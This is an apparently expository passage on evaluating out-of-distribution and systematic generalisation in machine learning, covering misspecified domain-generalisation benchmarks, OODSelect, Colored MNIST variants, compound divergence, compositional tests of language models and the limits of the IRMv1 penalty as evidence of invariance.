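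The choice of models matters with real data too. In 2023, Teney, Lin and colleagues found downward slopes on several real datasets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues attribute that result to a more diverse selection of models.

### When a test penalises a spurious feature

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the reassuring pattern comes from badly chosen test data. As Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains, they call a benchmark *misspecified* if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on the shifted data. To reveal reliance on a spurious feature, a test set has to satisfy

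$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f_{\mathrm{inv}})>\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f_{\mathrm{all}}),$$

where $f_{\mathrm{inv}}$ is the best model that uses only invariant features and $f_{\mathrm{all}}$ is the best model for the training data.

An earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes a shift that achieves this. The spurious correlation must reverse in the test data, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

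We can work out how weak is weak enough in a simple case. Let the answer $Y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The invariant feature is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1 in every environment. The spurious feature is $\theta Y$ plus independent noise of variance $\tau^2$, with $\theta=\tau=1$ in training. The best rule for the training data adds the two features and predicts the sign of the sum. Its accuracy in any environment is

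$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+\theta}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}\right),$$

and the invariant feature alone gives $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%. The test therefore penalises use of the spurious feature exactly when the fraction in brackets is below 1. If the noise stays the same, the accuracies are:

| Strength θ of the spurious feature in the test | Both features | Invariant feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
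| 0.5 | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1 (reversed) | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The feature has to lose almost 60% of its strength before the invariant model does better on the test, though a full reversal isn't necessary. At a new hospital where the feature kept half its strength, the model that relies on it would still do better. If $\theta$ stays at 1, the noise variance has to more than triple.

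Nobody knows $\theta$ for a real dataset, so Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues test for an observable effect instead. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. A dataset with a strong upward line therefore fails their check, which requires only a collection of trained models and two scores for each. However, the result depends on which models are in the collection. With the models that all followed colour on 20% of the images, the check would have rejected even a test set that penalises colour heavily.

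Their audit covered datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a suite of ten datasets with shifts from real use, such as tissue slides from different hospitals. Most of the datasets they audited still showed accuracy on the line. The correlations that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues later measured give an idea of how strong the pattern is:

- 0.99 for tumour detection on slides from one hospital in WILDS
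- 0.98 for toxic comments in CivilComments, also from WILDS
- 0.89 for a camera-trap location in Terra Incognita
- 0.85 for chest X-rays
- 0.81 for the sketches in PACS

By this standard, all five fail as tests of invariance. Colored MNIST with reversed colours passes by construction, since the digit rule is more accurate than the colour rule whenever $p$ is above 0.25. CivilComments is less clear, because Stanford HAI reports that the framework did find a problem with spurious correlations there. The result may depend on which comments are used as the shifted data.

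### Subsets where better models do worse

A test set can fail as a whole and still contain many examples that penalise spurious features. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues built a method called OODSelect to find them. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. They then searched for a subset of a chosen size $S$ on which shifted accuracy falls as ordinary accuracy rises. The number of possible subsets is astronomical, so they gave each example a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimise

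$$\mathrm{corr}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\mathrm{OOD}}\bigr)+\lambda\Bigl(S-\sum_j s_j\Bigr)^2 .$$

The first term is the correlation across models between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples. The second keeps the subset close to the chosen size. They counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a real reversal, and the largest subsets that met this standard were:

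| Dataset and held-out environment | Shifted examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, one hospital's archive | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, one photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, one location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
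| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Only the chest X-rays have such a subset covering more than half of the shifted data.

Chance is a poor explanation for the X-ray result, even though anyone who searches 71,433 X-rays for the ones that better models get wrong will find some. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose each subset using 60% of the models, tuned the search on another 20%, and measured the correlation on the remaining 20%. On those unseen models, the correlation was −0.99 for a selected subset of 30,000 X-rays and 0.85 for random subsets of the same size. The X-ray result also held when the unseen models came from different families of network, though the strength of the correlation changed.

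Two of the other checks are less convincing. The hardest examples usually gave a correlation near zero, which the paper takes as evidence that OODSelect doesn't just find difficult or mislabelled cases. But if every model gets an example wrong, accuracy on it doesn't vary, so the correlation is bound to be zero. Wrong labels could also produce a negative correlation, because a better model's predictions are more likely to differ from a mistaken label. Mislabelling might explain a subset of 250 sketches, though it can hardly explain one that makes up 77% of an archive.

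The paper also reports that its conclusions hold for rank correlation, which outliers affect less. But for hospital 5, a selected subset of 500 slide images had an ordinary correlation of −0.87 and a rank correlation of +0.33, so a few unusual models may be responsible for the reversal there.

A strong negative correlation can also go with a small loss of accuracy, because it measures how consistently accuracy on the subset falls as models improve, not how far it falls. If accuracy falls on 77% of the X-rays as models improve but rises on the whole set, it must rise more than three times as fast on the other 23% as it falls on the 77%.

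The features the models rely on are harder to establish. The selected X-rays had nearly the same share of "no finding" labels as the full set (39% and 38%), so the search hadn't simply selected for one label. They did include a larger share of patients with a certain class of pleural condition (68% compared with 61%), and the mix of sexes and races also differed. At the camera-trap location, the selected photographs included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded ones included centred bobcats in daylight. The team had AI models describe what set the selected photographs apart, but the descriptions weren't reliable.

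The reversal seems tied to the training data. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and weren't specifically trained on these datasets, showed positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 between the ordinary images and the selected ones. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, since both sets may be new to those models, or both may have been in their training data.

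They also discuss the view that a correlation isn't spurious if it helps on average. This is a fair point for someone who cares only about average accuracy at that hospital. But for a patient in the subset, choosing the model with the higher ordinary accuracy makes a mistake more likely.

### One environment or the average of many

The original Colored MNIST test uses a single environment, with $p=0.9$. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested models in 19 environments, from $p=0.05$ to $p=0.95$. They compared IRMv1 with two later variants, IRM-Game and Fishr. IRM-Game trains a separate final predictor for each environment and averages them, while Fishr penalises differences between environments in how the gradients vary. IRM-Game ranked first at $p=0.9$, followed by Fishr and then IRMv1, but the order was reversed below $p=0.4$.

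They proposed reporting the average accuracy along with the gap between the best and worst environments:

| Method | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.2% | 90.7 points |
| IRMv1 | 67.1% | 3.4 points |
| IRM-Game | 65.7% | 8.8 points |
| Fishr | 67.5% | 4.4 points |
| ERM, shown only grey images | 73.4% | 0.3 points |

ERM's average and gap are close to those of the pure colour rule, which would be 50% and 90 points. Judged by the gap, IRM-Game is the least stable of the three variants, which was not visible from the single test. Training in smaller batches narrowed its gap to 1.7 points, so the instability came partly from how it was trained.

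Neither number is enough alone, since a model that ignores its input has no gap. The gap is also harder to interpret on realistic data. On PACS it was 14.3 points for ERM and 15.0 for IRMv1, but some environments may be harder than others, which would produce a gap even for a perfectly invariant model.

An average can hide a complete failure. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) shows this by adding a fourth environment to DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST. In the usual three, the colours match the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. In the added environment, they match 70% of the time in setting *a* and 20% in setting *b*. The worst accuracy was far below the median for all the baseline methods in setting *a*, while the two were much closer in setting *b*.

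We can see why by assuming that ERM follows whichever feature is more accurate in the pooled training data. The digit is right 75% of the time. When the 10% environment is held out in the original version, colour is right on 85% of the training images, so ERM follows colour and scores 10%. When either of the others is held out, the training environments disagree about colour, so ERM follows the digit and scores 75%. The same reasoning gives:

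| Environments | Average for ERM | Worst for ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 90%, 80%, 10% | 53% | 10% |
| Setting *a*: 90%, 80%, 70%, 10% | 59% | 10% |
| Setting *b*: 90%, 80%, 20%, 10% | 75% | 75% |

The 53% is close to the 52.0% that ERM scored in DomainBed, which is an average of two good results and one very poor one. Setting *a* raises the average by 6 points without making ERM any less dependent on colour. In setting *b*, ERM looks invariant because each training set already includes an environment with reversed colours. A good worst-case score there shows that ERM can drop a feature when the training data include an environment where it fails, but not that it would drop the feature without such an environment.

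### Pretraining that covers the test

Except on the digit datasets, DomainBed uses networks that start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on labeled ImageNet photographs. The "unseen" environment may therefore resemble labeled images that the network was trained on before the experiment began.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters by comparing two ways of training on the benchmark's training environments. One updates the whole network, and the other updates only the last layer, which leaves the features from ImageNet pretraining unchanged. If the benchmark measured what a network learns from the training environments, updating the whole network should give higher accuracy.

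Full training averaged 65.5% on Office-Home, against 67.9% for training the last layer alone. On PACS, the result depended on the test environment. Full training and last-layer training scored almost the same on photographs (97.4% and 97.7%), but 77.1% and 45.9% on sketches. In most cases, the more a test environment resembled ImageNet, the better last-layer training did by comparison, so a high score on photographs is mostly evidence about the features learned from ImageNet.

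Another explanation is that full training damages good general features, which would lower accuracy in a new environment even without any overlap. To separate out the effect of labels, Yu and colleagues tested networks pretrained on ImageNet's images without the labels. Full training then did better on Office-Home, by 57.3% to 43.4% with one such pretraining method. This fits their account but isn't decisive, because these networks had still seen the images, and their features were much weaker to begin with, which left full training more to improve.

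They recommend pretraining without labels or not pretraining at all, and testing each trained model in several environments. Testing in several environments also limits how much a model can gain from settings chosen using the test data. On three environments of NICO++, a large collection of photographs grouped by background, choosing settings by test accuracy raised average accuracy by 1.26 points when each environment could have its own settings, and by 0.72 points when all three had to share the same settings.

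Pretraining on public web data makes the problem worse, because the training data may include the benchmark itself. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues mention this possibility for the vision-language models they tested. It means nobody can say with confidence which environments are new to such models.

### What a better benchmark needs

A better benchmark needs test data in which the correlation between a known spurious feature and the label is much weaker or reversed. Stanford HAI gives the example of a 2019 study of X-rays showing collapsed lungs. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube. A test that penalises reliance on the tube would need many X-rays of collapsed lungs taken before treatment, when a missed diagnosis does the most harm. More X-rays from another hospital wouldn't help if they were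 also taken after treatment.

The benchmark in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* covers nine methods and six datasets, and includes tests with corrupted inputs and with one type of input missing. These tests are useful, but they don't necessarily reverse a spurious correlation, so they can't replace a test that does.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for unplanned events that changed these correlations, such as a pandemic. They also recommend against averaging over datasets and against choosing models by tests that don't reflect the intended use. The last recommendation is hard to follow. In Colored MNIST, the settings that made IRM work could be found only with data from the reversed environment.

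OODSelect can get more out of existing data, but high accuracy on one of its subsets isn't proof of invariance either. The subsets consist of examples on which models with lower ordinary accuracy tend to do better, so a method could improve its score there by becoming worse at the task in general. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues sensibly propose looking for methods that improve accuracy on both the subset and the full set.

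OODSelect requires a moderate amount of computing, with a reported total of about 1,300 hours on a single graphics card for the six datasets (106 to 350 hours each), and other researchers can reuse the published subsets. Knowledge about the data is harder to get. The chest X-rays came with records of each patient's sex, race and conditions, so it was possible to check who was in the subset. OODSelect also found 35,000 tumour images from hospital 4 on which better models tend to do worse, but it is harder to explain what sets these images apart because they came without such extensive records.

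## What is systematic generalisation, and how has it been measured?

Researchers can build a test that penalises reliance on spurious features by recombining familiar parts, for example by showing cows on beaches and camels in pastures. Success on such new combinations is called *systematic generalisation*. The term comes from research on language, where it has a broader meaning, so a model can generalise systematically in one sense but not the other.

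### Jump and jump twice

Someone who understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" also understands "jump twice". In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are poor models of the mind because they only learn associations and can't capture this kind of regularity. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the claim with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English that a network has to translate into actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, and divided the commands between training and test in four ways:

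| Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on at most 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

The last two tests have the same form, yet their results differ by 89 points. Lake and Baroni attribute this to the training data, in which the action LTURN appears in many contexts, including commands such as "walk left", while JUMP appears only as the translation of "jump". Adding a few combinations with "jump" to the training data gradually raised accuracy on the remaining combinations, to 38.3% with 8 added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner that had extracted the rule for "twice" from the other verbs would not have needed these extra examples.

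*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Lake and Baroni also criticised their own first results in a follow-up that tested new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right". They found more evidence of systematic behaviour, but still concluded that the networks did not learn to compose.

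Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2019), in *Systematic Generalization*, tested models with questions about pairs of objects in images, after training the models on only some of the pairs. They concluded that dividing a network into modules may not be enough for systematic generalisation, and that training may also need explicit constraints or built-in assumptions.

### Combining parts or ignoring one

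Li (2022), in *On a Built-in Conflict between Deep Learning and Systematic Generalization*, gives a formal definition for labels that consist of several factors, $y=(y_1,\dots,y_K)$. If $Y_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the set of labels in the training data, every test label must satisfy

$$y\notin Y_{\mathrm{train}},\qquad \forall i\;\exists y'\in Y_{\mathrm{train}}:\ y'_i=y_i .$$

In systematic generalisation, the label as a whole is new, but each of its factors appeared in the training data. For example, if the training data contain blue rectangles and green triangles, a blue triangle is a new combination of a familiar colour and a familiar shape. Li notes that other researchers call this compositional generalisation.

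In *Systematic Generalisation with Group Invariant Predictions*, Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021) brought the term into work on invariance with a narrower meaning. In their test, an object appears with another object's usual background. They note that the earlier literature also covers new combinations of the meaningful parts themselves, which they leave aside.

The two versions test different abilities. Every word of a SCAN command affects the answer, so a network that ignores "twice" gets "jump twice" wrong. In the test by Ahmed and colleagues, a network should ignore the background, and it can pass without being able to combine anything. Read literally, Li's definition excludes this test, because the label is only the name of the object, and every name occurs in training. It is safer to infer invariance from the ability to combine than the reverse. For example, a network that correctly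 names both the shape and the colour of a blue triangle, after the training described above, can't be inferring the shape from the colour.

### Four tests of one model

Ahmed and colleagues describe an input as a composition of two kinds of factor, $x=C(h_s,h_n)$. The semantic factors $h_s$ are those that people would agree contribute to the label, such as the shape of a digit. The non-semantic factors $h_n$ are everything else, such as its colour. Each of Ahmed and colleagues' four tests has its own rule for choosing the two:

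| Test | Semantic factors | Non-semantic factors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $h_s\sim p(h_s\mid y)$ | $h_n\sim p(h_n\mid y)$ | A 7, coloured as in training |
| Systematic shift | $h_s\sim p(h_s\mid y)$ | $h_n\sim p(h_n\mid y')$, where $y'\neq y$ | A 7 in the usual colour of a 3 |
| Non-systematic shift | $h_s\sim p(h_s\mid y)$ | $h_n\not\sim p(h_n)$ | A 7 in a colour absent from training |
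| Unfamiliar objects | $h_s\not\sim p(h_s)$ | $h_n\sim p(h_n)$ | A 0, absent from training, in the usual colour of a 3 |

The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from", and $\not\sim$ means that the value lies outside the range seen in training. The first three tests measure accuracy. The fourth has no correct answer, so it measures whether the model is less confident about unfamiliar objects than about familiar ones. Its score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% if confidence separates the two perfectly.

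For their version of Colored MNIST, Ahmed and colleagues gave each of nine digits its own colour in 80% of its training images. They left the labels alone, unlike the original version, where a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a network that reads shapes can be right almost every time. They then trained ordinary networks on two versions of the data that differ only in the other 20% of the images. One version uses unrelated colours for them, and the other uses the usual colours of other digits:

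| Colours of the other 20% | Ordinary | Non-systematic shift | Systematic shift | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 99.6% | 53.3% | 38.7% | 7.7% |
| Recombined | 98.7% | 85.1% | 97.6% | 46.6% |

The first network is slightly more accurate than the second on the ordinary test, but 59 points less accurate under systematic shift. It must be able to recognise shapes, since a rule based on colour alone would get only about 82% on the ordinary test. But when a digit has another digit's usual colour, the network often classifies it by colour.

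A network that relies on colour could well score worse than chance on unfamiliar objects, because every zero in the test has a familiar colour, while some of the ordinary digits don't. If the test used all 10,000 MNIST test images, of which 980 are zeros, assigning confidence at random would score about 10%.

The second network's 97.6% should also be interpreted with caution, because its training data already contained digits in other digits' colours. If the 20% were spread evenly over the eight wrong colours, each would appear on 2.5% of a digit's images, so the test combinations would have been rare in training but not new. With colours it had never seen, the network's accuracy was 13.6 points below its ordinary score. It seems to have learned that nine particular colours are uninformative, but only partly that colour in general is.

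Training on more varied combinations seems to help image generators as well. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that, with a fixed number of training images, showing more combinations of shape and colour helped more than repeating the same ones.

A single shifted test can also miss differences between methods. Ahmed and colleagues pasted photographed objects onto coloured backgrounds and compared ten methods, including these five:

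| Method | Ordinary | Non-systematic shift | Systematic shift | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.6% | 26.8% | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| IRMv1 | 91.6% | 32.3% | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| Group DRO | 43.1% | 41.3% | 43.2% | 20.1% |
| Feature matching | 89.9% | 55.0% | 27.4% | 8.8% |
| Predictive group invariance | 78.2% | 55.6% | 51.6% | 18.8% |

All the methods except ERM used a split of the training images, inferred from the data, into a majority with the usual colour and a minority without it. Group DRO gives more weight to the group with the higher error. Feature matching makes the distribution of features within each class similar in both groups. Predictive group invariance, the paper's own method, does the same for the average predictions.

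The last two methods tie on unseen colours but differ by 24 points when familiar colours appear with the wrong objects. Group DRO's accuracy is almost the same on the first three tests, but below 50% on each. ERM's accuracy of 1.1% is far below the 11% expected from guessing among nine classes, so it must almost always classify images by their background.

These scores depend on how Ahmed and colleagues chose the settings. They used validation data in which half the examples had systematic shifts. On Colored MNIST, predictive group invariance scored 98.5% under systematic shift when they chose the settings this way, but 58.2% when they chose them by ordinary accuracy alone.

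### How new are the combinations?

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) uses a number to measure how new the combinations in a test set are, instead of only classing each one as new or not. It calls the basic parts *atoms* and the combinations *compounds*. For example, a network might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" The atoms are equally common in both sets, but the compounds differ.

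If $p_k$ is the frequency of compound $k$ in training and $q_k$ is its frequency in the test, the compound divergence is

$$\mathcal{D}_C=1-\sum_k p_k^{0.1}\,q_k^{0.9}.$$

The compound divergence is 0 when the frequencies match and 1 when no compound occurs in both sets. Because the exponent on $p_k$ is small, whether a compound occurs in training at all matters much more than how often it occurs. For example, $0.05^{0.1}$ is about 0.74, but $0^{0.1}$ is 0. The atom divergence has the same form, but uses atom frequencies and sets both exponents to 0.5. A good test of composition has a high compound divergence and an atom divergence close to 0, so that atoms are about as frequent in the test set as in training.

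We can apply the formula to cows and camels. Half of the pictures show each animal, half show each background, and each pair of animal and background counts as one compound. The atom divergence is then always 0. (Keysers and colleagues use larger structures as well, and weight them to avoid counting overlapping ones twice.)

| Animals on their usual background in training | In the test | Compound divergence | Test accuracy of a background rule |
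|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.15 | 10% |
| 100% | 50% | 0.46 | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0% |

The background rule does much worse in the second row than in the third, even though the second row has a lower divergence. Compound divergence measures how unfamiliar the combinations are, not how much relying on a spurious feature would lower accuracy, so a low-divergence split can still be a severe test of invariance.

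Compound divergence predicted accuracy well for language. Keysers and colleagues generated 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who made them, and trained three kinds of network to translate them into database queries. With a random split between training and test sets, all three translated 97% to 99% of the test questions correctly. With a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom divergence of at most 0.02, they translated only 15% to 19% correctly. On SCAN, the same change reduced accuracy from almost 100% to between 1% and 6%. Compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy across splits, while differences in length explained 11% to 22%.

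### Language models since 2025

Those networks learned only from the training set they were given. Modern language models first train on huge amounts of text, but they can still have trouble with new combinations. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) describes web tasks that combine familiar components, with 100 tasks for each number of components. When the number of components rose from 3 to 8, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 85% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 97% to 46%.

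Some decline is inevitable, because a task with more components has more places to fail. If each component succeeded or failed independently at the rate implied by the three-component tasks, the success rates with eight components would be $0.85^{8/3}$, or 65%, and $0.97^{8/3}$, or 92%. The observed rates are about 46 points lower for both models. Combining the components therefore adds difficulty, though crowded pages may be part of the reason. Both models are also small by the standards of late 2026. The paper's method raised their eight-component success rates to 61% and 88%.

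The training method also affects generalisation. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) found that models trained to imitate correct outputs overfit the combinations that were frequent in training. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the final output, generalised better.

Models also generalise much better when they write out their reasoning. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested models on sequences of up to nine operations after leaving one operation out of all multi-step training examples. Models that wrote out intermediate steps stayed accurate even with nine operations, while models that answered directly did poorly whichever operation was left out.

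Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of six letter-substitution codes, each of which replaces every letter with another. On new sequences, models that gave only the final answer scored exactly 0% at every length from two codes to six, while models that wrote out each step were almost perfect.

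### Why the definition is unsettled

All of these tests need a list of parts. Keysers and colleagues have one because they wrote the rules that generate their questions, but a photograph of a cow doesn't come with one. Even in SCAN, the parts can be listed in more than one way. If the parts are words, the model had not seen "turn left" in combinations before the test, but if they are actions, it had.

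If the designer of an invariance test overlooks a spurious feature, the test won't recombine it. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) analysed a case with two spurious features of different strength. They proved that dividing the data into a majority and a minority, as Ahmed and colleagues did, can leave the best "invariant" model dependent on the weaker feature. Such a model could do well on every recombination of a feature the designer had thought of while still depending on one the designer had missed.

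Which combinations count as new is also debatable. Pruthi and colleagues argue that an unseen sequence of operations isn't necessarily new, because it can do the same thing as one seen in training. For example, sorting the letters of a word doesn't change which letter is most frequent, so "sort, then take the most frequent letter" is equivalent to just taking the most frequent letter. They trained models to give only the final answer to sequences of six such text operations, and varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training. Accuracy rose from about 0% when no test sequence had an equivalent to roughly 80% when all did.

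The result depends on how similar two sequences must be to count as equivalent. When Pruthi and colleagues required matching outputs on at least 1% of inputs, accuracy on sequences without an equivalent in training was 4%. When they required matches on 95%, accuracy was 84%, because many near-copies of training sequences counted as new. They conclude that a test combination is truly new only if it produces a new overall relation between inputs and outputs. Their measure also shows why splitting the data randomly into training and test sets can overstate how well a model generalises.

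Nobody can check all of a large language model's training data for equivalents of the test examples. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this problem combination leakage. They avoid it by showing the model every example in a task and asking it to write a program that reproduces them. In their task, each letter of a four-letter string determines four cells of a 4-by-4 grid, and each letter has two possible values, which gives 16 examples. A program that lists all 16 examples scores 0, and one that correctly states the separate effect of each letter scores 100.

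The scores depended strongly on the layout. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in 2025, scored 96 when each letter controlled a row, 27 when each controlled a column, and less than 1 when each controlled four random cells. The structure was equally simple in all three cases, and the model had enough examples to infer it.

Correct answers may not settle whether a model is systematic. In the same paper, Xu and colleagues also gave models 8 of the 16 examples and asked for the grids of new strings. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 87% of the time when each letter controlled a square block of cells, but its programs for that layout scored only 2. Across models and layouts, accuracy on new strings was not significantly correlated with program scores. The correct answers could still have come from a systematic process, because a model may use a rule that it can't write down. Xu and colleagues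 note that researchers disagree about whether correct results are enough or the rules matter too.

A network's errors can give some evidence of how it produces its answers, even without inspecting its internals. In a typical run of Lake and Baroni's "turn left" test, all 45 errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. The network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". A person who understood the words would be unlikely to make that mistake, so even an accuracy of about 90% is weak evidence that the network had learned the rule.

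The system under test may also include more than the network. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied programs that split a long task into short pieces and pass each piece to a language model. They trained these systems on short tasks and tested them on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. The best kind of program kept much more of its performance than the language model alone did. They suggest this is because each call to the model still resembles what it has seen before, even though the whole task is new. For someone who only wants the long task done, the system generalises. But its success isn't evidence that the network could handle the new combination by itself, because the program gives it only familiar pieces.

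## Does a small IRM penalty show that a model is invariant?

A small IRMv1 penalty does not show that a model is invariant. The penalty, which IRM adds to the training error, can be exactly zero for a model that relies on colour and large for one that ignores it. It looks like a better measure than accuracy because it is based on the definition of invariance, while accuracy depends on which examples a test includes. Calculating it also requires no data from a new environment, only knowledge of which environment each training example came from.

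### From the definition to the penalty

IRM's definition requires one final predictor to be the best in every environment. We could measure how far a representation is from meeting this definition by finding the best final predictor in each environment and calculating its distance from a shared one. Arjovsky and colleagues considered this for squared error and rejected it because the distance is discontinuous at the representation they wanted to find.

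*Invariant Risk Minimization* uses an example with an invariant input $X_1$ and a spurious input $X_2$ to show the problem with penalizing the distance between the shared final predictor $w$ and the best final predictor for each environment. Let the representation be $(X_1, cX_2)$, where $c$ scales $X_2$, and let $w$ put a weight of 1 on the first part and 0 on the second. In the environment with $\sigma^2=10$, the best rule puts 0.091 on $X_1$ and 0.909 on $X_2$. The best final predictor therefore puts a weight of $0.909/c$ on $cX_2$, so the distance grows without limit as $c$ approaches 0. At $c=0$, the representation no longer contains $X_2$, and the distance drops to 0. An algorithm that reduces the distance in small steps would move away from this invariant solution.

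Arjovsky and colleagues therefore used the normal equations, the standard condition for $w$ to give the lowest squared error, and measured how far $w$ is from satisfying them:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{lin}}(w,\Phi,e)=\bigl\|\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]\,w-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)Y^e]\,\bigr\|^2 .$$

In the example this works out to $c^2\sigma^4$, which falls smoothly to zero:

| c | Squared distance between predictors | Violation of the normal equations |
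|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

One more problem remained. Dividing the representation by 10 and multiplying $w$ by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the violation 100 times smaller. To prevent this, Arjovsky and colleagues fixed $w$. They proved that for linear models a single number is enough, so they set $w=1$ and let $\Phi$ produce the whole prediction $f$. If we measure error as half the mean squared error, the penalty in environment $e$ becomes

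$$\bigl(\mathbb{E}_e[f^2]-\mathbb{E}_e[fY]\bigr)^2 .$$

The expression in brackets is the slope of the error as a scaling factor on $f$ moves away from 1. The general IRMv1 penalty uses the same slope for other kinds of error.

A zero penalty therefore means only that multiplying all predictions by the same number would not lower the error. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) calls this the IRMv1 invariance condition. IRM's original definition is much stricter because it allows the final predictor to be any function of the representation, not just a multiple of it.

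### Models with almost no output

A model that always outputs 0 has an IRM penalty of 0, since both averages in the formula are 0. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the ordinary training error to rule out this model, but left open whether other non-invariant predictors could have both a low training error and a small penalty.

In practice, the ordinary error doesn't always prevent the empty model. Huh and Baidya (2022) found in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* that training with IRMv1 often produced it. On two versions of Colored MNIST, these networks had a cross-entropy of 0.69 in both training and test environments, the value for a model that assigns each label a 50% chance for every image.

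A model that relies entirely on colour can also have a small penalty if its outputs are small. Suppose the label is $+1$ or $-1$, colour matches it 80% of the time, and a model outputs $k$ for one colour and $-k$ for the other. Its penalty is $(k^2-0.6k)^2$, which is 0.16 when $k=1$ and about 0.00003 when $k=0.01$. Both versions make the same decisions and are right 80% of the time. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) analyses a simple model whose output is scaled by the product of two weights. It finds that when the weights are near zero, the leading term of the penalty is of fourth order in them, so halving both makes that term 16 times smaller.

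### A colour-dependent model with no penalty

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) answered the open question in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, using a simplified Colored MNIST. Each image consists of two numbers, a digit $d$ and a colour $c$, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The digit matches the label 90% of the time in every environment, while the colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The digit and colour are independent given the label.

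The best predictor that uses only the digit is $0.8d$. But consider

$$f=0.625\,d+0.331\,c .$$

Let $b$ be the share of images whose colour matches the label minus the share whose colour doesn't, so that $b=0.6$ in the first environment and $0.5$ in the second. The average of $dc$ is $0.8b$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[f^2]=0.625^2+0.331^2+2(0.625)(0.331)(0.8b)=0.5+0.331\,b,$$

$$\mathbb{E}[fy]=0.625(0.8)+0.331\,b=0.5+0.331\,b .$$

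The two averages are equal whatever $b$ is, so the penalty is zero in every environment of this kind, and adding more such environments to the training data can't reveal the problem.

The sign of $f$ always equals $d$, because 0.625 is larger than 0.331. The model is therefore right 90% of the time everywhere, even when the colours reverse, so accuracy can't reveal the problem either. But the model's score for a positive digit still changes with colour, from 0.956 with a positive colour to 0.294 with a negative one.

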